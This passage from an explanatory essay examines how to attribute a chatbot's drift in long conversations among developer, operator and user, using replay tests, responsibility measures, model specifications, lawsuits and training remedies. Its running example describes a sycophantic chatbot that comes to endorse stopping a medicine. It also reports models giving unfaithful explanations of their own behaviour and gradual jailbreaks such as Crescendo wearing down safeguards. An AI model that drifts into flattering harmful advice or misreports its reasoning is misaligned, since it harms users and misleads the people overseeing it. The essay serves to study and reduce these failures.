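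The researchers checked whether the marked text affected behavior by deleting the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest and letting the target model rewrite its replies from the first edited turn onward. A conversation was eligible if its unedited replay again ended in an unsafe reply. One judge found 99 eligible conversations and another found 51. By both judges' scores, 84.3% of the unsafe final replies became safe.

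Deleting the same number of words at random made 49.5% and 43.1% safe by the two judges' scores, so the choice of words accounts for only about 35 to 41 of the 84 percentage points. Deleting words from a list of suspicious vocabulary succeeded less often than random deletion according to both judges, so MTAG-Probe does more than delete alarming words. It still depends partly on phrasing, because paraphrasing the user's messages lowered its turn-level F1 from 61.9 to 46.9.

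### Why MTAG-Probe can't find the operator or the model

MTAG-Probe takes the model's replies into account, but it can mark only user turns, and the conversations it works on have no system prompt. In the medicine transcript, it could identify the patient's complaint at turn 2 as the message that mattered most. It could not mark the half-agreement at turn 3 or the operator's request for agreement, even if removing either would have prevented the endorsement. The paper states this limit, and the tool suits its intended purpose of finding user-provided evidence in attacks, but it can't be used to decide whether the user, the model or the operator was responsible.

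The replay results can't fill this gap because they include the effect of the user's words on the model's later replies. For example, deleting part of the patient's complaint at turn 2 might change the model's half-agreement into a plain suggestion to call the doctor, and any resulting improvement would count as evidence against the user's message.

A tool that can assign responsibility to any of the three sources would need labels from edits to the system prompt and the model's replies as well as the user's messages. It would have to replay each edit twice, once keeping the later replies and once regenerating them, to separate the edit's direct effect from its effect through those replies. It should allow negative scores, since the model's first reply in the medicine case protected the user. Some edits should change several parts at once to catch redundant causes. Because a transcript doesn't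 record the model's disposition, the tool would also have to compare models as well as mark text.

The marker's training data would also need some conversations in which each source was the main cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a dataset's design can determine the result. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of successful ones arrived through responses from outside services, but 84.6% of the labeled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the result couldn't show that this route was more dangerous. A marker trained only on jailbreaks written by users would probably learn to attribute drift to users.

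Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that some trained judges had learned a different kind of shortcut. In records of an agent playing a text game, planting an error had accidentally removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps. Judges trained on these records found 99.7% to 100% of the errors, compared with 58.8% for an untrained GPT-4.1. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered the trained judges' scores by 31 to 99 percentage points and the untrained judges' scores by at most 9. On another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The natural errors also came from different kinds of task, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting, but it is a reason to test any marker on naturally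 occurring drift.

### Asking a model what happened

Asking the chatbot why it endorsed stopping the medicine is easy, and it will probably give a fluent explanation. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether such explanations are true. They gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and required them to end with a line naming anything the answer had relied on. Then they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer in at most one of the four reruns, and as irrelevant if it did so in at least three.

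Nine of eleven frontier models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of irrelevant ones, and GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. Averaging each model's accuracy on influential and irrelevant suggestions gives scores from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

In MTAG-Bench, by contrast, models asked to identify evidence blamed user messages almost every time. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why the results do, but a question that assumes there is a culprit may well encourage a model to find one. Whatever the reason, a chatbot's explanation isn't good evidence of how much of the drift the user caused.

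Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models using the results of their reruns as labels, which raised the models' scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting other influences, such as search results, so the labels have to cover every source an investigator cares about.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task of having an independent judge name the agent and step responsible for a failure. Language models beat random guessing but struggled with long records, and according to Shah, the best accuracy at naming the exact step was about 14%. Some errors occur because the judge isn't told what counts as decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failed airline-service runs in which the labeled step came late, when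 the agent gave up. In 32 longer runs, a GPT-4o judge chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labeled step 6 times. Explaining the labeling rule to another judge roughly doubled its accuracy, though always choosing the last step was still more accurate. An investigator should say whether "decisive" means the first mistake, the largest rise in risk or the last chance to recover.

A model can still suggest what to test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. Larger models more often produced edits that changed the classification. An investigator could ask for such edits to the medicine conversation and then rerun it with each one.

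### Costs

The times below come from *Tokengeist*'s tests on a single data-center processor, with small open models and one statement to explain.

| Method | Cost for one transcript | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal (ContextCite) | 64 copies, about 10 to 26 seconds | Misjudges parts that can each cause the harm alone |
| Backward tracing with attention (Tokengeist) | About 0.6 to 1.2 seconds | Mistakes the origin of information for the cause |
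| Regenerating from every turn | 15,600 replies for 200 runs from each of 12 turns | Overlooks replies the model would usually give anyway |
| Trained marker (MTAG-Probe) | One pass through a small model, after costly training | Blames the user when another source was the cause |
| Asking a language model | One request | Gives a plausible but untested account |

### An order of tests for the medicine conversation

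The quick methods are best used to choose which edits to run. Several less demanding tests should come before any search for individual turns, because they may show that no turn was decisive.

1. Recover everything the model received at turn 12, including the system prompt, any user profile, the model version and the settings. Replay it unedited 200 times to check the record and set a baseline. If the endorsement recurs in only 3% of runs, the user was mostly unlucky.
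2. Ask the final question as an opening message, with enough context to make sense, both with and without the operator's prompt. If the model already endorses stopping at turn 1, the later conversation wasn't needed.
3. Run the eight versions. Together with the first two steps, this takes about 2,000 replays, and it shows which of the three sources to search.
4. If the system prompt matters, remove its instructions singly and in groups. If the replies matter, regenerate from turn 7 and then from earlier or later turns, depending on where the rate changes. Random removal, backward tracing or a judge can suggest further candidates.
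5. Test the strongest candidates again with 200 new replays each. This step is easy to skip, but if an investigator screens all 23 parts with 20 replays each and none of them matters, the lowest rate will still be around 0.50 by chance, compared with a true rate of 0.70. The new tests should use several replacement texts, include an edit to an irrelevant passage, and remove the leading candidates together as well as separately.
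6. Give the unedited transcript to other models, ideally including an earlier version of the same one. If the previous version endorses stopping in 5% of replays and the current one in 70%, the investigator should look at what changed between the versions, even if step 5 has found a decisive turn.

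## From cause to responsibility: developers, operators and users

The model writes every harmful reply, so it is always the nearest cause of the harm, but it can't pay compensation or keep a promise to do better after the conversation ends. Only the developer (here, the company that trained the model), the operator and the user can answer for the turn-12 endorsement in the medicine conversation. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

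Causal shares don't determine which of the three should be held responsible, partly because a party can control a harm that it did little to cause. In an earlier invented example, the weakening of the operator's rule explained little of the rise in endorsements, but a reminder just before turn 12 prevented most of them. An operator who knew about the problem and left out such a simple reminder would bear much of the responsibility, even if the system prompt's causal share was small. The developer's control is broader, since training affects every app built on the model. The patient controls only their own messages and whether to keep chatting.

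The parties' knowledge is just as uneven. A developer can run thousands of long test conversations, and an operator has the logs of its own app. The patient usually can't see the system prompt but knows their own medical history and could mislead the model about it. If the patient falsely claims at turn 8 that the doctor has agreed, part of the responsibility shifts to the patient. Foreseeability covers what a party should have expected, whether or not it did. A company that offers a warm, agreeable companion should expect some users to complain repeatedly about their medicines.

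Intent can distinguish two users whose messages have identical effects. If someone testing a jailbreak typed the same eleven messages as the frustrated patient, a replay would give U the same effect of 0.60, but most people would still judge the two users differently. They would also judge an operator who wanted patients to quit their medicines much more harshly than one who only wanted a pleasant app.

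### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a formal measure of how close a cause came to being decisive. In their main example, Mr. B wins an election 11–0. Changing any one vote would have made no difference, so a simple counterfactual test finds no cause at all. Chockler and Halpern count a vote as a cause if the result would depend on it after some change in the other votes. Its degree of responsibility is

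1 / (k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before that vote becomes decisive. Those changes mustn't overturn the result by themselves. If five of the other ten voters switch sides, B wins only 6–5 and each remaining vote for B is decisive. So k is 5, and each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If B had won 6–5 in the first place, k would be 0 and each of the six supporters would have a degree of 1.

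Redundant replies in a chat work like surplus votes. Suppose ten of the eleven earlier replies in the medicine conversation were agreeable, and any six of those ten would have been enough to produce the endorsement. Four of them would have to change before any one of the rest became decisive, so each of the ten has a degree of responsibility of 1/5.

The measure also distinguishes two patterns that have identical Shapley values. When harm requires the system prompt, the user's messages and the earlier replies together, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. When any one of them is enough, each has a degree of 1/3, because the other two must change before changing it would prevent the harm.

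The formula works only for outcomes that either happen or don't, so the eight invented rates have to be converted before it can be applied. One way is to choose a threshold, such as endorsement in more than half of replays, and count every version of the conversation that exceeds it as harmful. The table treats S, U and A as separate inputs, so it covers only direct effects.

| A version counts as harmful if it endorses stopping in | System prompt | User's messages | Earlier replies |
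|---|---|---|---|
| more than 50% of replays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| more than 25% of replays | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| more than 10% of replays | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Under the 50% standard, neutralizing the system prompt lowers the rate to 0.40, which makes the conversation acceptable. Under the 25% standard, that isn't enough, and no change to the other parts makes the prompt decisive. Under the 10% standard, the prompt would be decisive if the earlier replies were neutral, because the rate would then be 0.12 with the prompt and 0.06 without it. The prompt's degree of responsibility therefore goes from 1 to 0 to 1/2 as the standard gets stricter, although the conversation is the same. The last row is also uncertain because it depends on distinguishing 0.12 from 0.10, which 200 replays per version couldn't do reliably.

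The degree of responsibility also depends on the causal model. Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle that either rock would shatter. In a simple model that includes only who threw, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model that includes the fact that her rock got there first, the degree is 1, unless the analyst rules out as unreasonable any scenario in which Billy's accurate throw misses. Two careful analysts could likewise disagree about whether to model the half-agreement at turn 3 separately from the pushing that led to it.

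Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to partly capture how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group that had played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted participants' judgments better than a simple counterfactual test or a rule based on how far off each player's count had been. This is evidence about people's intuitions, which may be wrong. The players also had equal roles, unlike the companies and customers involved in a chatbot's reply.

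People also tend to pick out whatever was abnormal as the cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causality that takes this into account. In the medicine case, a frustrated patient is normal, but a health conversation governed by a general instruction to agree is arguably not. Someone applying this definition might single out the operator's prompt even though the user's messages had a larger measured effect.

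### Blame depends on what each party knew

Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for something narrower than its everyday meaning. An action's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting:

blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

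A doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it's dangerous for people with high blood pressure may be fully responsible for the patient's death but not at all to blame. A lawyer could reply that the side effect was well documented and the doctor should have checked. The doctor's blame is high when judged by what the doctor should have known. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories differ on whether to judge blame by what the agent knew, what the agent should have known, or what became clear afterwards.

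The companion app's operator is in much the same position as the doctor. If, before launch, the operator sees a 2% chance that its request for agreement would be decisive when a patient pushes to stop a medicine, and otherwise expects it to play no part, its degree of blame is 0.02. If a few days of testing would have raised that estimate to 60%, its blame relative to what it should have known is 0.60. Operators and developers also make choices for many conversations at once. If the request is decisive in one conversation in 5,000, an app with 100,000 conversations a month will produce about 20 endorsements of stopping a medicine a month because of it. The operator can therefore foresee harm that would look like a freak accident to any one user.

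Another of their examples uses probabilities. Joe sprays insecticide, which raises Glenn's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and Glenn catches one. Of every 30 people who catch a cold in these conditions, 20 would have caught it anyway, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, Joe's share of the damage is $100.

The same calculation works on the endorsement rates without a cutoff, as long as no part ever prevents an endorsement that would otherwise have occurred. With the recorded replies held fixed, the request for agreement raises the rate from 0.40 to 0.70. The chance that an endorsement would not have occurred without the request is therefore 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. The chance is 86% for the user's messages and 83% for the earlier replies. These percentages overlap, so they can't be treated as shares of a whole.

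American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and 43% would fall short. But the request also made the earlier replies more agreeable. When that effect is included, the rate in the earlier invented example rises from 0.162 to 0.642, and the chance that the request made the difference becomes 0.480 / 0.642, or about 75%. An expert witness could therefore help either side by choosing whether to hold the earlier replies fixed. The total effect seems the fairer basis for deciding what the operator's choice did to the patient, because the operator's prompt was in place from turn 1.

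Chockler and Halpern explicitly leave out motives and the alternatives an agent had, both of which matter morally. Their measure also differs from some legal rules. If Suzy and Billy shatter a $100 bottle together and Billy is broke, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy under joint and several liability, a standard American doctrine, even though her share might seem to be $50. Similarly, a developer could have to pay an operator's share if the operator has little money.

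### How developers assign the roles

Developers publish their own accounts of who may tell a model what to do. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" with five levels of authority. The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists them as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules. System messages come from OpenAI, while "developer" in this list means a business that builds on OpenAI's models. An operator's prompt therefore ranks below OpenAI's instructions and above the user's. Guidelines are defaults that even an implicit cue can override.

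OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the chain of command as fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the company's division of labor: OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. By this account, if a model abandons a boundary after eleven turns of pushing, the problem is primarily OpenAI's, because OpenAI was responsible for training the model to respect it.

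The revision also changed how OpenAI sorts risks. Mowshowitz reports that the old categories were misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new ones are manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or operators. Drift can fall into more than one of them. In the medicine conversation, the operator asked for agreement and the patient asked for reassurance, but neither asked the model to stop mentioning the doctor. The model's endorsement resulted partly from following a harmful instruction and partly from a failure that originated with the model.

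In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that a model could cause harm simply by following instructions, but said it should still follow them except in categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer. Under the new Spec, the model should help someone like the patient reflect and raise consequences they have overlooked, without making the decision for them. A chatbot that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a phrase Mowshowitz quotes, fails to meet this standard, and one that refused to discuss the patient's doubts probably would too.

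Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses a similar ranking with more emphasis on judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator roughly like a relatively trusted employer, and a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Operators can restrict or adjust what Claude does, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. They must also accept Anthropic's usage policies, which makes them responsible for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. For the companion app, that would include checking how an instruction to agree with users affects Claude's replies when someone mentions a medicine.

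Such an agreement can divide responsibility between the two companies, but it can't release either of them from what they owe the patient, who didn't sign it. It also makes an operator responsible for something it can only partly control. A small app company can test its prompt, but it can't retrain the model or inspect its internal activity, and the model's developer may replace the model with a new version that behaves differently.

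Anthropic also holds uninstructed behavior to a higher standard than instructed behavior. It compares this to a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments spontaneously than for doing so at the client's request. It likewise treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. But the endorsement is meant to inform the patient's decision to stop the medicine, so the patient's freedom to choose does little to excuse it. The distinction between instructed and uninstructed harm would help in reading real transcripts, where chatbots have sometimes added framings or claims that their users hadn't asked for.

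These documents describe intentions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The documents also differ in whom they bind. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment doesn't cover an independent companion app that uses OpenAI's models and instructs them to agree with everyone.

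### Replies without authority

Neither developer gives the model's earlier replies a place in the ranking. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI explicitly gave no authority to assistant messages, tool outputs or quoted text. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an early 2025 version, likewise places untrusted text at the bottom of the ranking. Under Anthropic's constitution, only Anthropic, operators and users can give Claude instructions, and other material in the conversation counts as information.

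The half-agreement at turn 3 therefore does not permit the model to endorse stopping at turn 12, and the turn-1 suggestion to talk to the doctor does not oblige it to repeat that advice. The model should judge each new reply by the instructions and facts that apply at that point. Having said something earlier is a reason to check that statement or correct it.

An earlier reply can still matter because a user refers to it. If the patient asks for "the second option you gave me", the request comes from the patient, and the old reply is needed only to interpret it. But if the patient says "You said yourself it may be wrong for me", they are using the model's concession as evidence. The patient is sincere, but the concession contains no medical knowledge that the model didn't already have, so quoting it shouldn't make the endorsement any more justified.

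The earlier replies have a large causal effect but no authority, so someone must be responsible for their influence. The developer is the obvious candidate, because it trained the model that gives its own past text so much influence. If the operator's prompt helped produce those replies, the operator shares responsibility for them. The user bears more responsibility if they deliberately draw out the replies, as in a Crescendo attack, or write them and label them as the model's. In the medicine conversation, the patient had no reason to think that an early concession would affect every later answer.

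Developers can rank messages by authority more easily than they can train a model to follow the ranking. In the Crescendo experiments on small open models, the labels on messages seemed to matter much less than their content. If that also holds for newer models, telling them that assistant messages carry no authority may not do much. Operators can still reduce drift by, for example, adding reminders or starting a new conversation, so the developer's failure to solve the problem in training doesn't excuse everyone else.

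### Lawsuits over long conversations

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product, so *Raine v. OpenAI* has no separate operator to share responsibility. The parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn users, and was negligent. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that nothing ended the conversations.

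The argument for a design defect is strongest where the danger comes from using the product as intended. OpenAI built a chatbot that invites long, personal conversations, and its protections were least reliable in those conversations. Under California law, plaintiffs can show a defect by proving that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Feasible alternatives matter to the second test, and replays could help show whether another design would have responded differently to the same messages. When Moore and colleagues replayed the histories of delusional users, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior far less often than GPT-4o. That suggests a safer design is possible, but GPT-5.4 came later, and a plaintiff would need to show that OpenAI could have built something comparable at the time.

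OpenAI responded in November 2025 that any harm had resulted at least partly from misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required parental consent for users under 18, and prohibited both using ChatGPT for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he began using it. The strongest form of this defense concerns causation as well as rules. A few alarming excerpts can misrepresent months of conversation, and someone already in danger might have come to harm without the chatbot. Replaying the transcript only estimates how the model would have replied, so it can't show what would have happened to the person, which is what the lawsuit is about.

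In California, misuse is generally a complete defense only when it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have expected it. A carefully engineered jailbreak might qualify in some cases, although companies do test for jailbreaks. When a distressed teenager keeps returning to the same subject, that is much harder to call extraordinary, whatever the terms of use require. Even when misuse isn't a complete defense, courts can reduce damages for the user's share of fault.

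In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This statement makes it hard to argue, in any later case, that nobody could have foreseen such a failure. OpenAI could answer that it had disclosed a limitation that every developer faced, and that admitting a problem doesn't mean having a solution.

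Adam died in April 2025, before the statement, so the plaintiffs would have to show what OpenAI knew or should have known by then. In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues reported drift within eight rounds of conversation, and the many-shot and Crescendo papers showed that long or gradual conversations could get around safety training. These studies covered personas and deliberate attacks, so they are better evidence that OpenAI should have tested long emotional conversations than that it knew what the tests would find. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, the two sides disagree about which state of knowledge should determine the company's blame.

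Courts have given little guidance on how to divide responsibility in such cases. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The companies involved later agreed to settle, so no jury decided the question.

The number of cases has kept growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Five private complaints, including a proposed class action, came in the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She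 confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that missing safeguards let ChatGPT worsen his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The number of similar complaints doesn't prove any one of them, but it makes it harder for a company to call the next case unforeseeable.

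### What users can be expected to notice

Anyone who argues that users should have stopped or looked elsewhere for advice assumes those users could tell something had changed. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested how well people judge a chatbot's internal state and whether a display helps. Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, one with a conventional assistant prompt and one with a role-play prompt. The researchers told participants to watch for changes in the chatbot's personality and had them rate it on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, before and after each conversation.

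For comparison, the researchers scored each trait by projecting the model's activations just before it replied onto a direction for that trait, much as Lu and colleagues did with the assistant axis. After rescaling, both the scores and the participants' ratings ran from −1 to 1.

In the first session, nobody saw the scores. Participants' typical error before chatting was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play chatbot. Ten minutes of conversation made their judgments slightly worse, with ratings that missed each chatbot's average scores by 0.64 and 0.69, respectively. In the second session, one group again saw no scores, another saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the largest change.

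Either chart reduced the error modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation compared with no chart. The updating chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount. Most of the benefit came with the role-play prompt, which is closer to a companion app. By the end of the study, people who had never seen a chart rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted it 0.27 points more, although their judgments were no better. People who had seen a chart didn't become more confident.

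The results are weaker evidence than they might seem about whether people notice harm. One participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy. Karny and colleagues counted this as a large error because the internal score was negative throughout, but the replies read as supportive, so the participant may have judged the text accurately. The study shows that people are poor at guessing a model's activations from its words, which is different from failing to notice that a chatbot has stopped recommending a doctor.

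The display might also do little to help the patient in the medicine conversation. In simulations with the assistant prompt, messages written to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages written to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. A chart could therefore stay nearly flat while the chatbot gave in to the patient. The experiment used a small open model and short conversations, so it can't show what users would notice over weeks.

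Still, these participants were looking for changes in the chatbot's behavior, and chatting made them more confident without making them more accurate. A patient who is upset and wants reassurance will probably be less watchful. A general warning that long conversations can become less reliable would tell the patient something relevant, but it doesn't seem to justify shifting much responsibility to users. Developers can measure internal signals and compare many conversations, while the patient sees a single chat in which every reply follows naturally from the last.

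## What attribution implies for training

When developers fine-tune a chat model on example conversations, they normally pick ones in which the assistant behaves well. By turn 12 of the medicine conversation, though, the model is continuing a conversation that contains its own half-agreement and eight later replies that built on it. Its training may have included very few examples of an assistant recovering from earlier mistakes like these.

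### How errors compound

Imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, has the same mismatch. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver is trained almost entirely on examples from the middle of the road. After one small steering error, it is in a position the recordings don't cover, so it is more likely to make another.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarizes a result that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over H steps, its expected loss then exceeds the expert's by at most roughly

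min{H, εH²}

The square comes from the possibility that the learner never recovers from an error. It makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), then gets that step and every later one wrong, H − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives an expected number of errors of about εH²/2 when errors are rare. With a 1% error rate, a model that always recovered would average 0.12 bad replies in a 12-turn conversation and 1.2 in a 120-turn one. A model that never recovered would average about 0.75 and 51.

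The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings and then acts on its own. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data include many of the learner's own mistakes and how to recover from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

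DAgger helps only if mistakes are repairable. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a bound in which μH replaces H², where μ is roughly the most damage one mistake can do if the expert takes over right afterwards. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, μ is as large as H and the advantage disappears. The half-agreement at turn 3 is repairable in this sense, but an endorsement that leads the patient to throw the pills away that evening may not be.

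Like the driver's actions, a chatbot's outputs determine what it sees next, but the bound describes a worst case, and most conversations go better than that. When Li and colleagues neutralized single replies in conversations that had gone badly, more than half of the edits changed nothing. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on their own outputs, not only on recordings of an expert.

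The second mistake may also have a different cause. The driver errs because the situation is unfamiliar, whereas a chatbot may err because it is continuing a familiar pattern. If so, training has to work against the tendency to continue patterns, which in-context learning depends on. Expert corrections are also harder to get. A driving instructor can say which way to turn the wheel, but people disagree about the best reply to a frustrated patient, and paying doctors to write one for every turn of thousands of chats would be expensive.

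### Operator text: training on conflicting instructions

If an operator's prompt forbids encouraging anyone to stop a medicine and the model breaks the rule at turn 12, the natural remedy is to train the model to rank the system prompt above the user. Stating that ranking in the prompt often helps little when instructions conflict, according to the research reviewed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

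*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) shows how the training works. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of a set of user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for following the system prompt where the two conflicted and helping with everything else. The half without conflicts matters because a model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore users.

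*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of harmless tasks, which make the right answer unambiguous. In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user asks it to swap the upper and lower case in the system message. The researchers trained two models to prefer outputs that follow the system message. On eight benchmarks without conflicts, both scored close to the original models, so the training doesn't seem to have made them less useful.

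Both exercises set one system message against one user message. Success on them doesn't show that a model will keep a rule after eleven turns of pressure from the user, especially if its own replies have already relaxed it. An exercise closer to that situation would put the conflicting request late in such a conversation.

Better ranking also wouldn't help if the system prompt is part of the problem. In the medicine conversation, the operator asks for agreement and the patient wants it, so there is no conflict for the model to resolve. A model that followed operators more faithfully might endorse stopping the medicine more often. In that case, the model needs training on the developer's limits on what operators may ask for.

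### User pressure: training against simulated users

To give a model practice with persistent users, researchers let it talk to a simulated one during training. In *MIMESIS* (2026), they first train a model to play the user and then freeze it. The chatbot holds a group of complete conversations with this user on each task, and each conversation earns a reward. A common algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group:

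advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *MIMESIS* also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The chatbot learns from these notes but never sees them during a conversation.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this approach to safety in conversations about images. A "tutor" model reads each reply, writes a follow-up attack and scores the turn for safety, usefulness and faithfulness. Without the usefulness score, the model being trained could score well by refusing everything. The training conversations start from a mix of benign requests, disguised risks and open attacks, which discourages the model from treating every user as hostile.

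The approach depends heavily on the simulated user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that some simulators sounded natural but were very poor at sticking to their assigned task. Rewarding simulators only for covering the task can make them sound unnatural instead, because they put all their information into the first message. A simulated patient who forgets about wanting to stop the medicine would put no pressure on the chatbot. Training with a patient who can never be persuaded would not teach the chatbot which replies get a real patient to call the doctor.

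Simulated conversations also take a lot of compute. *DRIFT* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning on recorded multi-turn conversations, weighted to approximate the objective of reinforcement learning. In the medicine case, however, a recorded patient can't respond to anything new the model says.

### The model's own replies: recovery and cleaned histories

Even ordinary fine-tuning involves choosing which replies the model should imitate. Developers commonly apply the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, either to every assistant reply in a conversation or only to the last one (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose direct-answer version learned from every assistant reply, while its reasoning version learned only from final replies. For the reasoning version, the developers cut each conversation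 at up to five different points, so that several replies could serve as the final one.

The choice of which replies to train on matters when teaching a model to recover from mistakes. Suppose the assistant in a training conversation mistakenly half agrees at turn 3 and corrects itself at turn 4. Training on every reply teaches the model to make the mistake as well as correct it, while training only on the turn-4 reply teaches just the correction. Splitting the conversation into several examples, each trained only on its last reply, works just as well if none of them ends at turn 3.

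Somebody still has to supply the good reply, and two studies get it from the model itself. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, worked on the accuracy problem that Laban and colleagues identified, in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. The model being trained writes its reply at turn t from the normal history. A slowly updated copy of the same model then scores that reply without seeing any of the earlier ones:

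trained model: P( · | S, U₁, A₁, …, Uₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

reference copy: P( · | S, U₁, …, Uₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Training moves the first distribution toward the second, token by token. For the final reply, the reference copy's context also includes the whole task restated in one block. About a fifth of the training steps use complete prompts, to preserve the model's ability to solve tasks given all at once.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average results on math, function calls, database queries and code were as follows:

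| Training | Task revealed in pieces | Task given all at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 79.3% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 53.0% | 77.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 55.2% | 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning anchored to single-turn performance | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| Cleaned histories | 66.1% | 78.6% |

Function calls improved the most, from 17.8% to 46.8%. Training on the earlier replies as well as the final one added 4.5 points, so training on the final reply alone still produced about two thirds of the gain.

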